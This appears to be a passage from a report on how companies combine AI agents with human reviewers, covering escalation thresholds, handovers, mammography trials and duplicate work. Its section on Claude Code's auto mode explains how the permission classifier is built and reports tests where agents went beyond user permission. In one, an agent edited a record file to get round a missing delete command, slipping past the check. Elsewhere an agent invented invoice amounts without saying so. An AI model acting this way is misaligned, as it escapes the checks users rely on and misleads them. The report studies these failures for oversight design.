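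The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around three minutes (an exponential distribution), and that one clerk works without breaks or fatigue. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average time to a decision at a 15% flag rate would fall from 48 minutes to about 26. Batch arrivals make the delay much longer. If the agent works overnight and leaves 100 flagged invoices at nine o'clock, the average decision comes about two and a half hours later, even though the flag rate is only 10%. The formula also gives a long-run average, so at 15%, if the queue starts empty each morning, the average time to a decision would still be rising towards 48 minutes when the office closed.

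#### Why the threshold must depend on the queue

Each extra flagged invoice delays the ones behind it. In this model, when the company flags 10% of invoices, one more adds about 21 minutes of total delay: 8 minutes for itself and 13 for the others. At 15%, it adds nearly 13 hours. If an hour's delay to one invoice costs the company $1, an escalation costs about $2.36 at 10% and $14.80 at 15%, including the delay. The threshold rises from 0.56% to about 0.65% in the first case and 4.1% in the second.

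In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) criticise earlier work on learning to defer for treating the cost of a review as fixed. In their model, the best escalation threshold rises as the backlog grows. Saketos and colleagues reach a similar rule, and their tests show that the rule matters only when reviewers can fall behind. According to Wang, Liu and Wang, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can already change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when it is short of staff.

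However, a higher threshold lets more wrong cases through on busy days, when the agent may also be less reliable. For example, if a large supplier changes its invoice format, the agent may make more mistakes and flag more invoices at the same time. Wang and Rachev find that the threshold should fall when the agent becomes less reliable, even though a backlog is a reason to raise it. Beyond a certain point, no threshold can keep both the errors and the queue under control.

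*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* takes a stricter view. If no threshold keeps errors within the limit and the workload within the reviewers' capacity, the system does not qualify to work without review, and the company must not loosen the threshold after seeing the test results. The two views are compatible if the company decides in advance how far the threshold may rise. Once the threshold reaches that limit, the agent should slow down or leave invoices unpaid until more reviewers are available.

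The order of the queue also matters, because an urgent payment should not wait behind a routine one just because it arrived later. Wang and colleagues add that an agent can keep searching while its question waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, which frees the person for another case. In their simulations with three or four agents, coordinating the questions cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

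### Handing over a half-finished case

An escalated case is often partly complete. The agent may have matched the order, emailed the supplier and reserved the money before it stopped. If the clerk has to reconstruct all this, a three-minute review can take much longer, and the queue grows. A usable handover for an invoice might look like this:

| What the clerk needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The reason for the escalation | The bank details differ from those used for the last payment |
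| The steps already taken | The order and delivery match; the agent emailed the supplier at 10:14; no money has left the account |
| The evidence | The invoice, the last payment and the supplier's registered details, side by side |
| The open question | Does the new account belong to the supplier? |
| The possible decisions | Pay, correct the details, hold the payment or pass the case to the fraud team |
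| The deadline and the default | The early-payment discount ends at 17:00; without a decision, the payment stays on hold |

As with approval requests, the list of steps should come from system records rather than the agent's own account. Each claim should also point to the document behind it. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, calls this a "receipt" and argues that every claim needs one because the person who signs is accountable for the answer and the model is not. Jin and colleagues' system gives reasons for each flag, such as an unfamiliar form or two models reading different values, so the reviewer knows where to look first.

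The clerk also needs a way to say that the evidence is not enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists four permitted actions: confirm, correct, abstain and escalate. It also recommends that companies measure how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change its correct results. The paper does not test these proposals with reviewers.

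The timing of a handover can matter as much as its content, particularly with customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that people who took over were much less able to rescue a conversation once the customer's mood had worsened.

The agent must stay paused until the clerk answers, as it would at an approval step. Otherwise it could pay the supplier while the clerk is still on the phone checking the account number. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies the same pause for escalations.

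## Exception handling in use: coding agents, customer service and cancer screening

Software already decides which cases get a person's attention in coding, customer service and breast cancer screening, but the exceptions go to different places. When a command is blocked, it usually goes back to the coding agent Claude Code, which looks for another way to do the task. A customer-service agent hands a failing chat to an employee. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read each mammogram, and the software sent the most suspicious ones to a second radiologist.

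### Coding agents: Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, now the starting mode for interactive sessions, an automated reviewer called the classifier decides on permission requests in the developer's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order in which the software checks each action:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow a type of command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, such as one that allows every Python command.
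2. Claude can read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try something else.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's explanations nor instructions planted in a file could sway the decision. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks the information to identify what a command refers to. If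 Claude cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether an earlier search showed that the job belonged to the user.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, mass-deleting cloud storage, running code downloaded from the internet, and merging a pull request that no person has approved. If the user says "don't push", it also blocks later pushes, although it can lose that instruction when the software condenses a long conversation. To lift a block, the user has to name the specific action. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch.

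After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves an action. In an unattended run, Claude skips the blocked action and continues with other work.

Mistaken blocks alone would rarely trigger this limit. In an early test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 calls on average. A session that reaches the limit probably has a persistent problem, such as an agent that keeps trying something forbidden. Anthropic says the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

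Anthropic's accounts give no figure for how often sessions reach the limit. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a block, but many of those blocks may never have reached a person. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer had earlier built a similar tool that approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Auto mode interrupts people much less than manual approval does, and according to Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

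#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

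The comparison was not randomised, so developers in auto mode may have been more careful or had safer work. "Manual approval" could also involve very little approval, because about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they also flag 150 harmless manual sessions and 400 harmless auto mode sessions, serious harm appears in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if its sessions run longer. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report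 harm as a share of all sessions, or assign the modes at random.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer at Gusto, one of its customers, switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live systems. A manager at another customer, the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

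#### Independent tests

The classifier errs most often in judging what the user has agreed to. In Anthropic's early test, it missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, "clean up the PR" does not give Claude permission to overwrite a branch's history. The classifier blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

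Ambiguous requests are much harder. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 clean-up tasks, many with vague limits, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the permitted targets (81%). One reason was that 36.8% of all changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, it sometimes edited the file that recorded them instead. This gap may be smaller in companies that keep such records outside the project folder. But the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review.

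In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%). The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 93%, and the one in Qwen Code approved 80%.

Most of these failures came from missing information. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, nothing in the request or the tools' output showed that the action was off limits. The researchers added the limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files for one component in the development environment. In a repeat test on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's classifier approved 16 without the stated limits and 2 with them. The agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs with the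 limits stated. Using a stronger reviewing model had not reduced the misses in Codex or Qwen Code.

The researchers wrote these statements from the answer key, so real users' instructions would be less complete. Even so, a company may gain more from writing down whose files and systems an agent is allowed to change than from buying a better reviewer.

| Test of auto mode | Actions beyond the user's permission | Share blocked | Permitted actions wrongly blocked |
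|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early test | 52 from real sessions | 83% | 0.4% of ordinary tool calls |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 from clean-up tasks | 19% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 from similar tasks | 46% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same 24 | 92% | 2% |

Clear limits don't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They used models from companies other than Anthropic as both agent and classifier, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product.

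They then replaced the classifier with a system called Caper. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and shows the observed effects to a reviewing model. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper rarely blocked harmless versions of the same commands. This works only for effects that stay inside the workspace, because Caper can't undo a payment or a sent email.

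### Customer service: handing over a conversation

Alibaba ran a randomised experiment on handovers on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. It involved 647 workers and 680,676 chats, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Of the workers, 302 supervised an AI agent on standard problems while handling other chats themselves, and 345 worked without the agent. Today's agents are much better, so the experiment's escalation rate is probably out of date, but the findings about customers and staff may still apply.

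Only about 6% of chats were standard enough for the agent to handle. Monitoring software escalated a chat when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated, and the supervising worker could also take over at any time. People took over 65% of the agent's 11,069 chats.

Chats eligible for the agent were about 15% shorter in the supervising group. Customers in these chats were not significantly more likely to contact the company again about the same problem within a week, but their ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings for the supervising workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%, and repeat contacts and ratings did not change significantly.

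The results varied widely depending on how the person joined the chat. The table compares the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
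| A worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |

The paper gives durations on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts to percentages.

When the agent handed over a technical problem, the chat took longer but the customer was no less satisfied. Customers gave low ratings when the agent finished alone, even though they contacted the company again no more often than usual. A company that tracked only repeat contacts would not notice that these customers were unhappy. But only 17% of chats received a rating, so most customers' opinions are unknown.

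Frustrated customers had the worst results. The software escalated these chats late, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and searched less actively for a solution. Part of the difference may come from the comparison. The researchers matched chats on characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but the matched customers had not necessarily become frustrated. Some of the customers who became frustrated with the software would probably have become frustrated with a person too.

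Earlier escalation might help, if software can recognise frustration in time. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that decides which customers need a person. In tests, more than 90% of its handovers were necessary, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed a person. But the software that graded the conversations agreed with human graders only about 60% of the time on subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration. The tests also don't show how well the agent would do with real customers.

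Alibaba didn't test what happens to staff who receive only hard cases, because its workers kept their ordinary chats. The researchers warn that full-time supervisors of AI agents could lose skills and become exhausted by angry customers, but didn't measure either effect. The lower effort in chats with frustrated customers is at most an early sign of these problems.

#### Escalating one step at a time

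A company can also escalate a single step and let the agent finish the rest. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the technology company T-Tech. One model, trained on records of support staff at work, proposes the next step on the operator's screen. A second model scores the steps that affect the customer, such as sending a message. If the score is above a threshold, the system carries out the step. Otherwise an operator takes over, and the agent later continues from the updated screen.

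The second model learned which steps to trust using data from a trial period in which operators accepted or corrected every important step. They accepted 92% of proposals to transfer a chat, but only 51% of proposed messages to customers. Of the rejections, 37% reflected operators' preferences or optional steps rather than errors by the agent.

T-Tech then tested the system on about 15,000 customers per group. Operators using the system spent 139 seconds of active time per customer, 39% less than the 227 seconds for staff working without it. Other operators graded the results without knowing which group they came from and found no significant difference in correctness. The agent completed 45% of sessions without an operator, but that figure includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, and some of those customers may have given up. The study's main measures did not include repeat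 contacts or satisfaction.

Another T-Tech test compared exception handling with a form of review-and-approve. An operator had to confirm the end of every session in one group, while the system could end sessions by itself in the other. Removing the required confirmation cut operators' time per customer by 20%, from 188 to 150 seconds, again with no significant change in correctness.

Customer satisfaction with AI agents seems to depend on the kind of problem. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares five deployed agents with expert staff on a score based on whether customers would recommend the service. Four agents' scores differed from the staff's by about 1 to 10 points. The fifth agent, which helps customers repay overdue loans, scored 23.6 points below the staff. The comparison is rough because the customers who reached expert staff may have had different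 problems from the customers the agents served.

### Cancer screening: the MASAI trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast screening programme to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also gave the radiologists its findings to help them decide.

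According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the AI group had 44% fewer readings. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so only around one woman in ten had a second reader. Radiologists still found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under standard reading. False alarms did not rise significantly. In an early analysis of 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

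The number of interval cancers is a better test than the number of detected cancers of whether screening misses fewer dangerous ones, because some detected cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, and they include cancers that the screening missed.

In the final results, interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to check that AI support was not worse by more than a set margin. It therefore provides good evidence that the programme could drop most second readings without missing many more cancers, but it does not establish that the programme would miss fewer. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was significantly higher in the AI group, by 6.7 percentage points. Specificity, the share of women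 without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The routing rule alone can't explain why fewer readings found more cancers, since it only removed second readings. The software's findings may have drawn radiologists' attention to suspicious areas. Radiologists may also have looked more carefully at examinations that scored 10, because cancer was much more common in those examinations. The trial tested the score and the decision support together, so it can't separate these explanations.

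#### What most companies lack

MASAI's designers could learn about mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, because missed cancers often become apparent later. Without follow-up, even careful review can look better than it is. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening found only about 70% of cancers, despite two readers per image. In payments, an unpaid supplier will complain, but a company may never learn that it paid too much if the supplier keeps quiet.

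The task was also unusually stable because every case involved the same kind of examination and the same question. Even so, a software update can change which cases get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one, using Norwegian records. With the newer version, the share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%.

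These figures also show why it mattered that a radiologist read every image. With the older version, about one in eight of the cancers that screening found were in examinations that scored 9 or lower. Screening would have missed them if nobody had read those examinations. In the invoice example, by contrast, the agent pays 900 invoices a day that no person sees.

MASAI's saving came from dropping second readings, so a company that reviews each case only once can't expect the same saving. If the invoice company copied the trial, a clerk would check all 1,000 invoices and a second clerk would check the riskiest 100. That would take 55 hours a day, compared with 50 for checking every invoice once and five for checking only the exceptions.

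## Parallel work: people and agents working at the same time

People and agents can work in parallel in three ways: by taking different parts of one job (split work), by processing the same case separately (duplicate work), or by having a person check and reverse actions while the agent carries on (review without stopping).

### Split work

Suppose a clerk spends an hour reconciling a supplier's monthly statement, with 40 minutes spent matching its lines to the company's records and 20 minutes on the phone with the supplier about a disputed delivery. To split the job, the clerk gives an agent the files and tells it what to match, and the agent matches the lines during the phone call. The clerk then checks the matches and combines them with what the supplier said, which may change some of them.

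As with escalated cases, the clerk should take the work where they improve most on the agent, but since tasks vary in length, the improvement should be measured per minute of the clerk's time. Suppose the agent gets 1% of matches and 20% of disputes wrong, the clerk gets 0.5% and 5% wrong, and each error costs $400. Handling a match takes the clerk three minutes and saves $2 on average, or about $0.67 a minute. Handling a dispute takes twenty minutes and saves $60 on average, or $3 a minute, so the clerk should take the disputes first.

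In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave the same 16 office tasks to 48 freelancers and four agent systems. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. One type of agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 a task, depending on its model, while the freelancers charged an average of $24.79. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. When one agent could not read scanned bills, it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. These agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, and current models make fewer such mistakes.

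The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, recommend giving agents the steps that a program can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leaving people the steps that depend on visual judgement. They tried dividing the work on a data-analysis task that an agent had failed because it could not navigate the file folders. A person collected the files and the agent did the analysis, this time correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This was a single demonstration on a task where the researchers already knew which step the agent would fail. The person and the agent also worked in turn, since the agent could not start without the files.

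#### The cost of joining the parts

The time people spend working with the agent matters more than the agent's speed. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents, counts specification, supervision, correction and integration as part of the total effort, and notes that integration or human decisions may become the slowest stage as agents improve. If the clerk spends 5 minutes instructing the agent, 10 checking its matches and 5 combining the results, the statement takes 40 minutes instead of 60. If the matches are unreliable and checking takes 30 minutes, dividing the work saves no time, even though the agent finished its part in seconds.

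Wang and colleagues found that, among freelancers who chose to use AI tools, those who gave AI a single step worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who gave it the whole task and then reviewed and repaired the result were 17.7% slower. The paper's percentages imply only about nine people in the faster group and three in the slower one, and the slower group may also have been less skilled.

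Coordination can fail before any work begins. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment in which some pairs of people had to meet, discuss the task aloud and then have AI draft a document from the transcript. Of 62 pairs, 23 (37%) could not carry out the procedure at all. On one task, pairs assigned the procedure scored lower than pairs who worked as they liked. The AI grader favoured longer documents, which explains some of the gap, but human graders also scored the assigned pairs lower.

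#### Sharing a workspace

Splitting a job in advance requires knowing its parts. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), the person and the agent instead divided the work as they went. Both could edit the same document and send messages at any time, and software notified each when the other made a change. In 150 sessions, 99 people used this workspace to plan trips, analyse data or write the literature review of a research paper.

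Users preferred the joint result to one the agent produced alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews. These comparisons do not show that the agent helped, because nobody did the tasks without it. The users were also judging work they had helped to make.

Communication broke down in 65% of sessions, for example when the agent worked without reporting its progress. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by ignoring earlier feedback. Satisfaction was lowest for the literature reviews, where users had firm views on how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step. The agent ran on GPT-4o, so current agents may communicate better, but strong preferences would still make a task harder to share with an agent.

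### Does the combination beat the better of the two?

A company that combines a person with an agent should expect a better result than either would get alone, because using only one could save money. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether such combinations do better by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

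Combinations of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended mainly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one experiment, when identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The invoice agent, with a 2% error rate, is probably more accurate than the clerks, so giving a clerk the final say on every invoice could make the results worse.

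The kind of task also mattered. Combinations did worse by 0.27 when people chose from a set of options, and better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two kinds of task.

These results provide little evidence about parallel work, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is closer to review-and-approve. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether dividing the task helps or harms.

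The overall loss also varies with the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no clear effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

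In the newer studies, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is the best evidence for split work, but it is only a correlation, and jobs that are easy to divide may suit AI for other reasons. Another limitation is that AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

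Another way to avoid the loss is to keep the AI's answer from influencing the person's, and duplicate work depends on this independence. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports well-documented gains over either people or AI alone when researchers collect independent judgements from both and combine them statistically.

### Duplicate work

Suppose the invoice agent and a clerk each process the same invoice from the original documents, and neither sees the other's entry. Software compares the two entries. If they match, the payment goes out. If they differ, a second clerk decides which is right.

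If the agent is wrong on 2% of invoices, the clerk is wrong on 5%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1% (0.02 × 0.05). Among 1,000 invoices, the agent alone is wrong on 19, the clerk alone on 49, and both on one. Comparing their entries therefore reveals at least 19 of the agent's 20 errors, and all 20 if their wrong entries on the shared invoice differ. Even 19 of 20 is a far higher share than people caught in the approval experiments.

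The second clerk has 68 disagreements to settle, most of them caused by the first clerk. At ten minutes each, they take about 11 hours, on top of the 50 hours or more spent processing every invoice by hand. If the second clerk chooses the wrong entry in one case out of ten, about seven wrong payments go out, compared with one from errors that appeared in both entries. So a company should take at least as much care in settling disagreements as in keeping the two entries independent.

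#### When errors are not independent

People and agents often fail on the same cases. A wrong price in the purchase order misleads both of them, and so does a smudged scan or an ambiguous rule. The share on which both are wrong is then

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)),

where p and q are the two error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one being wrong says nothing about the other. The figures below assume that they make the same mistake whenever both are wrong.

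| Correlation | Invoices both get wrong, per 1,000 | Agent's errors exposed, out of 20 | Differences to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least some work. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and AI models tried to tell real images from synthetic ones that someone might offer as legal evidence. The correlation between which images people got right and which ones individual models got right was 0.26 to 0.34. A correlation of that size makes shared errors about ten times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. The correlation for invoices may be higher or lower, so a company would have to measure its own.

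Replacing the clerk with another model would save labour but give much less protection, since the models in that study had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

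Showing the clerk the agent's answer also removes the protection, because the clerk then reviews the agent's answer instead of working separately. If the clerk catches 60% of the agent's errors, 8 wrong invoices in 1,000 get through instead of 1. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 17 would get through.

### AI as the second reader of mammograms

Breast screening has used duplicate work for decades. According to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, having two people read each mammogram and settling their differences raises cancer detection by 6% to 15%. Several studies have tested AI as one of the two readers, whereas MASAI used software to decide which images needed a second radiologist.

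In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's findings. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's findings in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) used these records in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* to work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

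| Readers | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI and the radiologists made partly different mistakes. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and it missed 23 that at least one radiologist flagged. For every 100,000 women, replacing one radiologist with AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, more than 90% of the saving would remain.

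The trial could not count cancers that all three readers missed, because only women with a suspicious finding had further tests. Duplicate work generally has this weakness, because comparing the results does not reveal cases where everyone makes the same mistake.

The hospital has used AI with one radiologist in routine screening since June 2023 (Karolinska Institutet, 2023). According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the change led to more detected cancers, more discussions and fewer recalls, as expected from the trial.

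#### Settling the differences

Radiologists took the AI's warnings less seriously than those from their colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a follow-up to the trial, in which radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the other group. Multiplied together, these rates show that a warning from the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often as one from a single radiologist. The radiologists may still have been right to dismiss most of the AI's warnings, because the cancer rate among the women they recalled doesn't show how many of the other women had cancer.

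Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could check the dismissed cases using more than three years of follow-up records from women screened at two British centres. They had 22 readers repeat the arbitration, the step that settles differences. Replacing the second reader with AI cut the number of readings by 46%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every proposed recall. The estimated time savings were still 36% and 44%, respectively.

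Before arbitration, one reader and the AI together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screenings and 34.0% of those found at the next one, at least about twice the share that two human readers flagged. After arbitration, 8.8% and 8.1% were still flagged, which was not notably better than the human pairs. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had some reason for doubt. They also correctly dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms.

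Independent reading had produced useful warnings, but arbitration discarded most of them. An accounts department could make the same mistake if the second clerk routinely sided with a colleague against the agent. Hiding whether an entry came from the agent or the colleague might prevent that, but it could also remove useful information. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists saw the first reader's marks before giving their own opinion. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the marks came from AI or a person, and in 13.6% when they did not.

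The same experiment shows the drawback of letting the second reader see the first reader's answer. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second found it in only 20 of 52 readings, although radiologists reading alone found 84% of all cancers in the sample. Cancers that one reader misses are harder to see, so seeing the first answer cannot be the only cause of the gap.

The number of differences to settle depends heavily on the task. In the trial described in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, experts completed 26,505 reviews of differences between the AI and the human readers, equal to 28.4% of all the X-rays. Readers said they could dismiss most of the AI's false alarms quickly, but a company whose agent and staff disagreed that often would need a large team to settle the differences.

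As in MASAI, the labour saved was a second human reader's, and a company with one clerk per invoice has no second reader. For such a company, duplicate work makes sense for a small group of cases where errors are very expensive, such as payments above $50,000, or for a limited period before it lets the agent act alone.

### Shadow running

Shadow running is duplicate work for a limited period, before an agent has permission to act. The agent receives the same live cases as the staff and records what it would do, but its tools cannot change anything. Staff work as usual without seeing its answers. The company compares the agent's answers with the staff's, settles the differences, adjusts the agent or its escalation thresholds, and repeats the test until the results are good enough.

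Live cases can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. Researchers first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. If the system had already been in use, it would have flagged the wrong number of women.

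Staff also make mistakes, so a company can't treat their decisions as the correct answers when it scores the agent. If the agent errs on 2% of invoices and the clerk on 5%, they disagree on 6.8%. A company that counted every disagreement as the agent's mistake would think the agent more than three times as error-prone as it is, and might then retrain it to copy the clerks' errors. Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements and check a sample of the cases where both agree.

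Shadow running works best for single decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. It is harder with multi-step jobs, because the agent's later steps depend on what its earlier ones would have changed. If the agent would have emailed a supplier but the clerk phoned instead, the supplier never answers the agent's email, so no one can see how the agent would have handled the reply. A simulated supplier can provide the reply, but the test is only as realistic as the simulation. A shadow run also can't show how staff will behave once they see the agent's answers. The British sites could measure how well the AI read mammograms, but not how often arbitrators would overrule it.

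### Review without stopping

In parallel work, the agent acts immediately and a person checks its work afterwards. The software records each action and how to reverse it, and the person reviews the record while the agent continues. If the person does nothing, the action stands.

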